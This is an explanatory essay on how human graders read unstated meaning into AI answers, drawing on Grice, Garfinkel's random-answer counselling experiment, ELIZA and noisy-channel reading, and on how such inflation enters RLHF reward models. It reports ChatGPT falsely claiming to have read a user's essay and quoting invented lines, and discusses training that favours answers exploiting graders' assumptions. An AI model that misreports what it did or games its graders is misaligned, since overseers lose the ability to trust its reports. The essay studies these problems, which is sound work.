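# How human graders' conversational inferences repair flawed AI answers

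## How people infer more than is said, and how AI answers are graded

Conversational inference is figuring out what a speaker means from the words, the situation and the assumption that the speaker is cooperating. People do it all day and seldom notice. Someone who asks "Are you coming to lunch?" and hears "I have a call at twelve" takes the answer to be no, although the reply doesn't mention lunch. Linguists and philosophers study such inferences in a field called pragmatics.

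The subject now matters in practice because AI developers rely on people's judgments of text. Graders score or rank language models' answers, and developers use the results to evaluate and train the models. Overseers read a model's output, or the reasoning it writes before answering, to decide whether to trust or allow what it does. Graders and overseers learned to read on text written by people, and readers of such text routinely fill in what the writer left out. If they do the same with a model's answer, they may credit the model with context, checks or reasoning it never had, and then score a meaning they supplied themselves.

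### Grice's maxims and the garage round the corner

The philosopher H. P. Grice, in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), gave the account of implied meaning that later work either builds on or attacks. He begins with two people talking about a friend who has taken a job in a bank. One asks how the friend is getting on, and the other replies that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The second speaker implies something he doesn't say, perhaps that the friend is the sort to give in to temptation. Grice coined the word "implicature" for what a speaker conveys without saying it.

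Grice's explanation starts from conversation in general. Talk is a joint activity with some common purpose, however loose, and each participant expects the others to contribute what the purpose requires at that stage. He calls this the Cooperative Principle and sorts the more specific expectations, the maxims, under four headings:

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
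- Quality: try to say what is true. Do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear. Avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, be orderly.

Grice saw the maxims as a special case of how people behave in any shared task. A man who is mending a car and needs four screws expects his helper to hand him four, and a cook who needs sugar does not expect salt. Grice suspected that following the maxims is reasonable and not just a habit, because conversation benefits people only if they broadly follow them, but he admitted that he could not yet prove it. A hearer who assumes that the speaker is following the maxims can use that assumption as a premise and infer much more than the speaker says.

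The petrol example shows how. A is standing beside a car that plainly will not move, and B walks up. A says, "I am out of petrol." B says, "There is a garage round the corner." In Grice's general pattern, A's reasoning runs like this:

1. B has said that there is a garage round the corner. On its face that is a fact about the neighbourhood.
2. A has no reason to think that B is being unhelpful, so the remark must bear on A's lack of petrol.
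3. It would have no bearing if B thought the garage was shut or had nothing to sell. So B must think that the garage is open and has petrol, or at least that it may.
4. B knows that A can work this out, and has done nothing to stop A from thinking it.
5. So B intends A to think it, or is willing to let A think it. B has implicated it.

According to Grice, A works this out from the meaning of the words, the maxims, the context, background knowledge (that garages sell petrol) and the supposition that A and B share all of it. His own gloss on the example is looser than the usual retelling. He says the garage "is, or at least may be open, etc." The hedge and the "etc." matter because Grice held that when several suppositions would each make a remark cooperative, the speaker implicates something indeterminate between them.

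An implicature can be false even when the sentence that carries it is true. If the garage closed an hour ago, B's statement that there is a garage round the corner is still true, but A walks there for nothing. If B knew it was closed, B misled A without saying anything false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Implicature* makes the same distinction using the example of a woman who declines a party invitation by saying "I have to work". If she does have to work but plans to go to the party anyway, her statement is true but she has misled her listener.

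A speaker can also cancel an implicature without contradiction. B can say "There is a garage round the corner, but it shuts at noon", but not "There is a garage round the corner, but there is no garage round the corner". The setting can cancel an implicature too. If A and B were drawing a map of the district, B's remark would imply nothing about opening hours. A rough test for whether a reader has added something to a text is therefore to attach its denial and see whether the result still makes sense. The test works well enough for the ordinary gaps in an ordinary answer, but it has exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a speaker who answers "Is Tom 65 or blind?" with "Tom is 65". He may well implicate that Tom is 65 or blind, but he cannot deny this without contradicting himself, because it follows from what he said.

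### The same steps on an AI answer

Suppose an airline has cancelled a user's flight, and the user asks a language model how to reach Boston tonight. The model replies, "There is a train at 14:05." A grader reading the exchange is in A's position. The reply would be useless unless the train went to Boston, so the grader infers that it does.

| What a grader may supply | Maxim behind it | A continuation that would cancel it |
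|---|---|---|
| It goes all the way to Boston | Relation | "but only as far as Providence" |
| It leaves from the user's city | Relation | "from a station two hours' drive away" |
| It arrives tonight | Relation | "but it gets in tomorrow morning" |
| It has seats | Quantity | "but it is full" |
| The time comes from a timetable | Quality | "if I have guessed the schedule right" |

The text contains only a train and a time. The reader infers even that the train leaves at 14:05, and that it leaves today rather than tomorrow.

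The grader infers that the train has seats because the answer doesn't say it is full. Grice also gives an example of inference from silence. A, who is planning a holiday in France, asks B where their friend C lives, and B says, "Somewhere in the South of France." A concludes that B does not know the town, since B would otherwise have named it. Similarly, the grader assumes that a helpful informant who knew the train was full would have mentioned it. That inference works for a clerk with the bookings on a screen, because the clerk would know if the train was full. A model with no access to bookings would have written the same answer whether the train was full or empty, so its silence is no evidence that seats are available.

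Step 3 of the petrol example ends in a belief of B's, which makes it difficult to compare a person with a language model, because whether a model believes or intends anything is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes implicating as an act of the speaker and inferring as an act of the hearer. What a speaker means depends on what the speaker intends, so a hearer can infer an implicature that nobody made. In *Language Models in Dialogue*, Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier proposal to judge AI systems only on whether their statements fit the facts, which avoids ascribing beliefs to them. They side with researchers who find something like belief in models' internal states.

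Grading can go ahead without an answer to that question. The grader makes the inference, and it is sound if something in the model's work supports what the grader filled in. Suppose two models give the same six-word answer about a train. If one searched a live timetable and found a direct train with free seats, it has earned most of the credit, while one that just produced a likely-looking time has earned very little. A grader who refused to make the inference would misread many good answers, so making it is not in itself a mistake.

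Inflation is how much a grader's score exceeds the score they would give if they judged only what the answer contains. If a grader gives the train answer 4 out of 5, but would give it 2 if they counted only the train and the time it states, the inflation is two points.

Miehling and colleagues point out that Grice wrote his maxims for symmetric conversation between two people, whereas conversation between a person and a model may be cooperative but is clearly not symmetric. They would still hold both sides to the maxims, and they add a maxim of transparency, which requires speakers to make clear the limits of their knowledge and abilities. In Grice's terms, this amounts to a duty to cancel misleading implicatures. Graders have not always rewarded such transparency; the same paper recounts that when Google was tuning its dialogue model LaMDA and the model was asked which island was its favourite,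 human labellers often gave negative feedback to "I don't know", though that answer was accurate.

Grice's theory has well-known weaknesses, and one of them limits what anyone can deduce about graders without observing them. People who hear "Some athletes smoke" commonly take the speaker to mean that not all do, and a Gricean explains that the speaker would have said "all" if it were true. The same reasoning would imply that it is false that several athletes smoke, since "several" is also stronger than "some", but nobody draws that conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects many such cases, and critics charge that the theory explains an inference after the fact without predicting which one people will draw. Other critics object that many speakers, such as a defendant under cross-examination, are not cooperating. The philosopher Wayne Davis, who presses both objections, still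 grants that hearers tend to assume cooperation until they have evidence against it, and the worry about graders depends only on that tendency. The table above lists what a grader may supply, but finding out what graders do supply requires studying them.

### Accommodation and charity

Readers also adopt what a sentence takes for granted. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), David Lewis observed that it is surprisingly hard to say something unacceptable because a required presupposition is missing. A stranger who hears that all Fred's children are asleep at once assumes that Fred has children. Lewis called this accommodation. Within certain limits, if a remark requires a presupposition that the parties did not already hold, they adopt it as soon as the speaker makes the remark. He contrasts this with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the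 rules, and his walking does not make it four balls. In conversation, the score tends to shift so that whatever someone has just said counts as correct play.

A model might write, "Show the conductor the rebooking code from your airline and take the 14:05." The sentence presupposes that the airline issued a code, and a grader who reads on without stopping has accepted that it did. This takes less effort than the inference about seats, because the assumption is built into the wording.

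Lewis held that accommodation happens provided that nobody objects. A user in a live chat can object by writing back "What code?", but a grader reading a finished transcript can object only by stopping, noticing the problem and lowering the score, which is much more deliberate than a puzzled reply.

Donald Davidson, in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), went further and argued that readers have no choice about being generous. Two friends watch a ketch sail by, and one says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but differ in where the smaller one stands.) If he has good eyesight and a clear view, he is more likely to be using the word "yawl" in his own way than to have mistaken the boat. His friend reinterprets the word so that the speaker's beliefs remain sensible. Davidson thought that all interpretation rests on this, because we need some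 idea of what a speaker believes to understand their words, and we need to understand their words to know what they believe. We can only start by assuming that the speaker is right about most things, which is why he wrote that "charity is forced on us". Anita Avramides, in *Charity Goes Deep* (2025), still reads the principle as something no interpreter can opt out of.

Davidson's principle of charity applies to interpreting a speaker as a whole, and it allows for errors that can be explained. A grader can therefore count a speaker right about most things and still mark a particular sentence wrong. If a model captions a photograph of a ketch "a yawl", the principle explains why a grader so readily thinks of the caption as a quirk of vocabulary, but it does not oblige the grader to treat it as one.

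These readers "repair" a text when they mentally correct its faults or fill in its gaps, often without noticing. Conversation analysts use the word more narrowly, for the ways speakers deal with problems in conversation. Psychologists have a related idea, the noisy-channel account of reading, in which people treat an odd sentence as a garbled version of a more likely one.

### How ratings become training

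Developers collect judgments in several forms, the simplest of which is a score. In *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens*, Panfili, Duman and colleagues (2021) had people rate the responses of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa from one (worst) to five (best). They deliberately left the points on the scale undefined, so each rater had to decide what a 4 meant. Some evaluators give firmer guidance, and according to Krause and Vossen (2024), in *The Gricean Maxims in NLP*, a number of them have based it on Grice's maxims. Asking for a relevance score in particular is somewhat circular, since a grader who follows Grice has already assumed that the answer is relevant in order to understand it.

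Graders may also rank several answers, write critiques, or choose the better of two. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that pairwise choices remain common because they are simple and suit statistical models of choice. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert puts two short poems about an optimistic goldfish side by side, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o, and asks which is better. Most people can pick one, but hardly anyone could write down the rule behind the choice. Developers collect choices because they cannot state precisely what they want from an answer. Lambert says in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference data serve as a proxy for it.

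To train on the choices, developers usually fit a reward model, a network that gives any answer a number. The standard recipe in Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), derives from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is

$$P(i > j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

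Writing $p_i = e^{r_i}$ turns the strengths into scores that can take any value, and the formula becomes

$$P(i > j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point wins about 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points wins about 88%. Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, adjusting the reward model to make the graders' actual choices as probable as possible.

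Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, puts this model to work. The RLHF Book, the web version of Lambert's text, describes three steps. Developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions, then collect preferences and fit the reward model to them. In the last step the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score higher. Developers also penalise it for drifting too far from where it started, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) sets out, so the quantity to maximise is roughly

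$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the KL term measures the distance between the trained model $\pi$ and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. The graders' choices drive the result either way.

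This procedure does not distinguish a preference for what an answer contains from a preference for what a grader read into it. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the reward represents whatever the grader based the choice on. Adding graders does not fix this by itself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooling many evaluators' choices does not recover a neutral human preference. If most graders fill the same gap in the same way, pooling will only reinforce that inference in the data. The choice of pairs also matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if the losing answer is obviously bad in every pair, the data may teach a model about format or refusals but little about subtle truthfulness. For example, a grader comparing the train answer with gibberish can choose without considering when the train arrives.

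The formula does have one reassuring consequence. Suppose that a grader's reaction to an answer is the sum of $v$, the value of its content, and $s$, the value of what the grader supplies. In a choice between answers A and B, the probability that A wins depends on

$$(v_A - v_B) + (s_A - s_B).$$

If the grader is equally generous to both answers, the second bracket is zero and the generosity doesn't affect the reward model. It can affect the reward model when one answer leaves more room for inference than the other. Suppose one answer is "There is a train at 14:05" and the other is "I can't see live timetables. Trains to Boston leave from the central station; check that yours arrives tonight and has seats." The longer answer rules out most of what a grader might otherwise infer from it. It may still win on its content. But if it loses because the grader assumed the short answer came from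 a checked timetable, the reward model learns to favour the short one. A formal model of graders' beliefs can then be used to work out the effects of further training.

### Telling repair from its look-alikes

An undeserved high score need not come from repair at all, and the other causes call for different remedies.

A missed error is an error that the grader never noticed. Suppose a train left at 13:05 and the model wrote 14:05. A grader without a timetable believes the sentence as written and adds nothing to it. If the model had written "There is a train at 41:05" and the grader had read it as 14:05, that would be repair, because the grader replaced a faulty meaning with a better one. Both can lead to a false positive, a wrong answer that a grader accepts as right. A timetable would help with the believable wrong time, but it might not help with the impossible one if the grader looks up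 14:05, finds it there and never notices the slip.

A halo effect is a general impression that spreads to judgments of separate qualities. When the model opens with a kind word about the cancelled flight and sets its answer out neatly, the grader warms to it and gives it higher marks for accuracy as well as for tone and layout. A bad impression can spread too, so three spelling mistakes can lower an answer's accuracy mark even though the train runs exactly as described. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A halo around the confident tone could explain this, but so could an inference under the maxim of Quality that nobody would sound so sure without evidence, and the score would look the same in either case.

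Leniency is a tendency to give higher marks than the standard warrants, whatever the cause. A lenient grader notices that the train answer lacks an arrival time but still gives it 4 out of 5, as he does nearly every answer. If he is equally lenient towards both answers in a pairwise choice, the leniency cancels out, for the same reason that equal generosity does. It remains in scores, where it raises complete answers as much as incomplete ones, which is one way to recognise it.

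The most direct way to detect repair is to ask graders what the answer told the user. If the answer named a train but didn't say when it arrives, a grader who writes "it gave a train that gets in tonight" has supplied the arrival. Another way is to add "I have not checked when it arrives" to the answer and see whether the score drops. A drop may mean that the grader was relying on an arrival tonight, or just that the grader dislikes answers that sound hesitant.

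To show that conversational inference has inflated a score, then, a researcher has to answer three questions.

1. Did readers supply the missing meaning? The score alone leaves this open. Paraphrases, or tests of what readers think the text contained, can settle it.
2. Did that raise their judgment of quality? A reader can fill a gap, notice the effort and mark the answer down for it, so evidence of understanding is not yet evidence of inflation.
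3. Could something else explain the result? Missed errors, halo effects and leniency are the usual candidates. There is also the possibility that the model had in fact checked the timetable and the grader guessed right.

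## Random answers that people found meaningful

An experimenter can find out how much a listener adds to an answer by choosing the answers before anyone asks a question. Any fit between a question and its answer is then either luck or the listener's own work. The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel ran experiments of this kind from 1946 onwards, and one became well known through his book *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967). Ethnomethodology was his name for the study of how people decide, in everyday life, what makes sense and what counts as a fact. *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures (1959)* (Garfinkel, 2019) describes the experiment at length and prints two complete sessions. Garfinkel handed out the paper at a congress in 1959, but the full text was not published until 2019.

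### The counsellor in the next room

Garfinkel recruited ten undergraduates by telling them that a department of psychiatry was exploring new ways to advise people about personal problems. Each student described a serious problem to an experimenter posing as a trainee counsellor, then asked him yes-or-no questions. The counsellor replied over an intercom from an adjoining room, saying "My answer is yes" or "My answer is no" after a standard pause. The student then unplugged the intercom so that the counsellor could not listen, recorded some thoughts about the answer, and plugged it back in for the next question. Garfinkel had taken the answers from a table of random numbers, and students who asked the same number of questions heard the same series.

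One of the two students in the printed sessions was Jewish and had been dating a girl who was not, and he sensed that his father disliked it. The other was doing badly in a physics degree. Both students received the same sequence of answers to their first nine questions.

| Answer | The student with the girlfriend asked | The physics student asked |
|---|---|---|
| No | Should I go on dating her? | Should I change my major? |
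| Yes | Should I talk to my father again? | Can I get the degree, if I have to take nuclear physics? |
| Yes | If he agrees but doesn't seem to mean it, should I still date her? | Can I improve my study habits? |
| Yes | Should my mother then have a serious talk with him? | Do I have enough incentive? |
| No | Should I tell her about the trouble at home? | Can I study at home? |
| No | If we marry, should I ask her to convert? | Should I come to school every evening to study? |
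| Yes | Should we raise our children in some neutral religion? | Should I go to the campus library? |
| No | Should we move away from our parents? | Can I develop good enough study habits? |
| No | Should we tell the children about the old difference, or let them think we always had the new religion? | Do you still believe I can get the degree? |

The counsellor first told the student with the girlfriend that he should stop seeing her, and two questions later that he should keep seeing her even if his father was only pretending to approve. The second answer surprised the student, but he decided that the counsellor perhaps didn't know what his father was like, and carried on. His ninth question offered two alternatives, and the answer was "no", which didn't indicate which one was right. He took it as a rejection of the second alternative and agreed, saying that the children should know because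 they would surely find out.

The counsellor told the physics student that he could improve his study habits and then, five questions later, that he couldn't develop good enough ones. Without objecting, the student built the reversal into his next question, asking whether the counsellor, given this, still believed in the degree. After another "no" he asked whether to quit school, and the counsellor said yes. The last two answers were that he would get a commission in the Air Force, which normally required a degree, and that he would never get a degree in anything. In his summary, the student said he had felt all along that inventing, the work he really wanted to do, did not require a degree.

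The student also treated the idea in his own question as something the counsellor had said, which Garfinkel found very common. When he asked about studying at school in the evenings, the counsellor answered "no" in four words, and the student said into the tape recorder, "He says I shouldn't come to school and study."

All ten students got through their questions without difficulty. When an answer puzzled them, they waited for later ones to clear it up. When two answers clashed, they assumed that the counsellor had since learned more or changed his mind, or that they had worded the question badly. They reasoned much as Grice's motorist does when he assumes that the garage round the corner is open. Garfinkel called this way of reasoning the documentary method of interpretation, a term he borrowed from the sociologist Karl Mannheim. A person treats each remark as a sign of some underlying pattern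 and uses that pattern to interpret the remark. Because each supports the other, someone who has found a pattern can fit almost any new remark into it.

Some students suspected a trick, but fewer tested the suspicion. The suspicion faded when the answers made good sense, and was least likely to last when the answers agreed with what the student already thought or wanted to do. Even suspicious students had trouble with the idea that the answers were random. They took them as signs of a plan to deceive them, which still assumes that somebody chose each answer for a reason.

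The experiment is very strong evidence that people supply missing meaning, because Garfinkel fixed the answers beforehand. It is much weaker evidence that the supplied meaning raised anyone's opinion of the advice. The student with the girlfriend called the answers helpful on the whole and said that he had taken each yes or no as the result of the counsellor "fully meditating" on his situation. According to Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, the students generally felt the advice was helpful. But Garfinkel reported both appreciation and criticism, and the physics student ended "somewhat unhappy". Nobody scored the advice, and there was no standard for judging it, so the advice to stop seeing the girl may have been right.

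Some of Garfinkel's followers argue that the effort of making sense of the answers left people more satisfied. To test that, Garfinkel would have needed a second group whose counsellor actually thought about the questions. Luck could also explain some of the approval. If a student leans towards yes or no on each question, random answers will match his leaning about half the time, and the student with the girlfriend said he might have given most of the answers himself.

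The experiment came closest to measuring inflation at the end, when the experimenters told the students about the deception. The students were intensely chagrined, and most revised their opinion of the procedure to stress its inadequacies. We would expect this if they had been crediting the counsellor with thought, but people who have just learned they were fooled also tend to criticize the whole experience.

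### What the students had reason to assume

It would be unfair to call these students gullible. *Gricean Charity* (Lee, 2006) describes the work of the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Denis Hilton, among others, who treat an experiment as a conversation between researcher and participant. Participants usually can't ask what a question means, so they assume the researcher has stated it clearly and included only what matters. They also see the researcher as an authority, so they have reason to expect that what he tells them is true and well supported.

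Lee's main example is the Linda problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised to study errors in judging probability. Participants read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, that she majored in philosophy, and that as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then rank eight statements about her by probability. Most people rank "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". That breaks a rule of probability, since for any two events

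$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A).$$

Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the description of Linda has no bearing on which is more probable. But participants who assume that the researchers included the description for a purpose will look for a reading of the task that makes it useful, and "probable" can also mean "plausible". On that reading, the popular ranking of "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" is sensible, because the description gives some support to Linda's being a feminist bank teller and none to her being a bank teller. Lee argues that researchers should not call the ranking irrational until they have found out how participants understood the question. Lee's alternative also needs evidence that participants took "probable" to mean "plausible".

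Garfinkel's students had good reason to treat "no" as a considered opinion. The invitation came from a psychiatry department, they were promised that the counsellor would answer as well as he could, and the pause before each answer must have sounded like thought. A student who dismissed the answers as random would have been right, but would have had very little evidence for it. The experiment therefore shows what people do when they have good reason to expect cooperation, but not how quickly they would stop expecting it if they had less reason to.

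Like the students, graders get their material from an organisation that presents it as the answer to a question, but they know that some answers may be bad and that their job is to find those. They also have less at stake in whether an answer makes sense, because it addresses somebody else's problem. Schwarz and Hilton's point still applies to any study in which researchers give people flawed text without telling them it is flawed, since such a study partly measures trust in the researchers.

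### ELIZA and the second violinist

People began to have conversations of this sort with a computer when Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, usually counted as the first chatbot, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1964 and 1966. The program searched what a user typed for keywords, picked the one with the highest priority, and applied a rule from a separate file called a script. The word "mother", for example, could prompt a question about the user's family. If the program found no keyword, it replied with a phrase such as "Please go on".

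The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly repeats patients' remarks back to them. Weizenbaum chose the role because such a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. Users could therefore interpret an empty reply as part of the therapist's method.

Stone and Stojnić (2026) recount in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that users who played along with ELIZA felt they were talking to a sympathetic listener. Even some of Weizenbaum's office staff, who knew that ELIZA was a program, wanted time alone with it. Weizenbaum was dismayed, and wrote of "delusional thinking" in quite normal people. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later gave the name "ELIZA effect" to the tendency to credit a system that converses in ordinary language with much more complicated processes and abilities than it has.

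Garfinkel was less surprised. At Harvard in 1967 and 1968, he studied ELIZA with several of Weizenbaum's collaborators. He had explained in a 1966 grant proposal that the machine appealed to him because an analyst can look up the exact rules it follows, while the user can't. Anything the user finds beyond those rules must come from the user. He had the same advantage with the random counsellor, though ELIZA's replies depended, in a shallow way, on what the user had typed.

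At a recorded meeting in March 1968, he compared the conversation to a piece for two violins in which ELIZA plays one part, and nobody can understand what ELIZA is doing until the other violinist plays. He agreed with Weizenbaum that the program contained no mystery, but he thought that explaining the program explained only one of the two parts.

In 1969, back in Los Angeles, Garfinkel and his student William Korn continued with LYRIC, a teaching program that could run similar scripts. They mostly tried to cause trouble, because they thought people's ordinary methods of making sense become visible when those methods fail. Garfinkel typed hesitations until the machine stopped working. Korn entered the words of a Beatles song and also wrote scripts that randomised the program's replies. The fifteen surviving runs test the program rather than its users and include no ratings, so they add little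 to the evidence on answer quality.

In a note on a printout, Garfinkel distinguishes a conversation as someone goes through it for the first time from the "docile text" left afterwards. A user at the terminal has to keep the exchange going without knowing what is coming, while a grader reads the docile text. Garfinkel's evidence about how people make sense of replies, from both the intercom and the terminal, comes from people in the middle of an exchange. He never tested whether it also applies to graders.

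Weizenbaum and Garfinkel were partly talking about different things. Suppose a user works out, while typing to ELIZA, why she is angry with her brother. She has understood something, mostly through her own work. If she also believes that ELIZA understood it, she is wrong. "Delusion" is a fair word only for that belief about ELIZA, and Garfinkel would not have judged whether it was true. He once told the sociologist Erving Goffman that, to do their job, sociologists had better believe in witches, meaning that they should explain how people make witches real to one another. But a grader has to mark ELIZA's part of the conversation separately from the user's, which Garfinkel thought could not be done without losing sight of what ELIZA was doing.

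### Whose meaning is it?

Philosophers and linguists have since argued over whether a program's half contains any meaning to begin with. Stone and Stojnić present the dispute as three claims that can't all be true:

- Chatbot output is meaningful.
- Output is meaningful only if whoever produced it intended to communicate.
- Chatbots have no such intentions.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that people understand one another by modelling what the other person believes and intends, even when reading an author they have never met. Readers do the same with a language model's output. In the paper's account, however, the model has no beliefs or intentions for them to model, because it learns from text alone and has never shared thoughts with a listener. Bender, Gebru and colleagues conclude that coherence is "in the eye of the beholder" and that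 the implicit meaning readers find is an illusion.

Their example of the harm comes from machine translation. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a program translated his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew. They warn that readers take fluent output for what the author meant.

In *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender still uses the phrase "stochastic parrots" for language models that people use to synthesize text. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* mentions that Margaret Mitchell, one of her co-authors, does not apply it to "AI systems". The 2021 paper had already suggested testing larger systems built around a model by asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces.

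The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the third claim. In their "whole hog" view, ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that knows things, wants things and makes assertions. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever never explain what it would mean for such a system to intend to communicate.

They give up the second claim, and their best arguments are about people. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the cat family, but slips and says that rats do, has said something meaningful but false, and would lose the point in a quiz. Or suppose a doctor accidentally texts a nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm", a message meant for the doctor's child. A nurse who then tests the patient is wrong about what the doctor meant but right about what the words meant. On this account, words get their meaning from their history and the conventions of the language, and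 a chatbot's words have the right kind of history, so "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true whoever or whatever produces it.

These views disagree about whether a repaired reading is an error. In the train example from the previous section, the model writes "41:05" and the grader reads 14:05. If Stone and Stojnić are right, the text has a public meaning and the grader has misread it. If Cappelen and Dever are right, the grader may have understood the model perfectly, as we understand a friend who misspeaks, and we still have to find out what the model had in mind. If Bender, Gebru and colleagues are right, there was no intended time for the grader to recover.

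That last position makes it difficult to say what is special about repair, because a grader who reads a correct "14:05" as 14:05 is also interpreting words that nobody meant. Stone and Stojnić raise a more general version of this objection, warning that the argument could make all meaning, including that of human speech, depend on the interpreter.

The two sides are closer than they seem on what the words leave unsaid. Stone and Stojnić argue that a chatbot's sentences have meaning, but deliberately don't claim that the chatbot means anything by them. A grader who infers that the 14:05 has free seats is relying on a helpful speaker, and on their view a chatbot's text can be meaningful without one. Like the nurse, such a grader understands the message but is wrong about the sender. Garfinkel's students were in a similar position. They heard "My answer is no" in English, with its usual meaning,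 but wrongly thought that someone had considered the question.

Stone and Stojnić also describe a case in which readers fail to be charitable. They quote a sentence from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." The sentence makes sense if "her" refers to Thatcher, but the people Kehler asked found it faulty and thought the speaker had used "her" by mistake for Reagan. Stone and Stojnić attribute this to a rule of English that matches the pronoun to the object of the first clause, and they say that readers can't get the sensible reading even if the speaker explains that Thatcher was meant. If they are right, grammar limits how far a generous grader can repair a sentence.

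It can be hard to separate what a sentence means from what the reader infers. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg sent ChatGPT a link to one of her essays, and it called the essay "a stunning piece" without having retrieved it. Stone and Stojnić argue that the suggestion that ChatGPT had read the essay comes from the words themselves, not from an inference by Guinzburg, because calling a piece of writing stunning in this way presupposes that the speaker knows the piece. When she asked outright whether it was reading her work, ChatGPT replied that it was reading every word, and quoted lines she had never written.

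If a grader believed the praise, the kind of mistake they made depends on which account is right. The grader repaired the answer if they inferred for themselves that the program had read the essay. But if that claim was already part of the meaning of "stunning", the answer contained a falsehood and the grader missed it. A log of what the program had retrieved would expose the problem in both cases, but only a grader who noticed that the praise depended on the program having read the essay would think to check it.

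## Implausible sentences that readers correct, and the effect of naming an AI as author

Garfinkel's students and the users of ELIZA had very little text, so they supplied most of the meaning themselves. Readers also reinterpret sentences that already have a clear meaning. Many people who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" report that the daughter received the candle, although by the rules of English the candle received the daughter. Psycholinguists have run this experiment often enough to know roughly how often readers will correct each kind of sentence.

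### Weighing a strange meaning against a slip

Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, explain such corrections by treating language as a noisy channel, the engineers' term for a line that sometimes garbles messages. Speakers misspeak, writers leave out words and readers misread, so the sentence a reader perceives may differ from the one the speaker intended. On this account, the reader considers what the speaker might have intended and weighs each candidate by how likely anyone is to say it and how likely it is to turn into the words the reader perceived. If $s_i$ is an intended sentence and $s_p$ the perceived one, then

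$$P(s_i \mid s_p) \propto P(s_i)\, P(s_i \to s_p).$$

The prior, $P(s_i)$, reflects how plausible the meaning is and how common the grammatical construction is. $P(s_i \to s_p)$ is the chance that $s_i$ would be corrupted into $s_p$. The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to", so the reader still has to divide by the total for all the candidates to get a probability.

Some invented numbers show how this works for the mother and the candle. Suppose there are only two candidates. The reader thinks there is a 99% chance that a speaker would mean that the daughter got the candle, and a 1% chance that a speaker would mean the reverse. Speakers drop a small word like "to" 2% of the time. The two products are then

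$$0.99 \times 0.02 = 0.0198 \quad \text{(sensible meaning, dropped "to")}$$

$$0.01 \times 0.98 = 0.0098 \quad \text{(strange meaning, no slip)}$$

and the sensible meaning has a probability of $0.0198 / 0.0296$, or about 67%. If readers answer in proportion to these odds, they will repair the sentence two times out of three. With a more careful speaker, who drops a word only 0.2% of the time, the figure falls to about 17%, and most readers should accept that the mother handed over her daughter.

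| What changes | Chance of a dropped word | Prior for the strange meaning | Words the speaker must have dropped | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 | 67% |
| A more careful speaker | 0.002 | 0.01 | 1 | 17% |
| Strange meanings are common here | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1 | 16% |
| A repair needs two words | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 4% |

Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi tested such predictions by giving people sentences followed by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the daughter received something. People read the plausible versions correctly nearly every time. Bader and Meng (2025) report in *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* that people took "gave the candle the daughter" literally about half the time, and "gave the daughter to the candle" about 60% of the time. By contrast, MIT News' *Decoding ‘noisy’ language in daily life* reports that people read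 sentences needing two changes, such as "Onto the cat jumped a table", literally about 97% of the time.

People also assumed a missing word more readily than an extra one. They often read "The businessman benefited the tax law" as if it contained "from", but were less willing to delete "from" in "The tax law benefited from the businessman". The theory predicts this too, because only a few words could have been dropped from a sentence, whereas an added word could have been almost any word in the language. Adding "from" by accident is therefore less likely than leaving it out.

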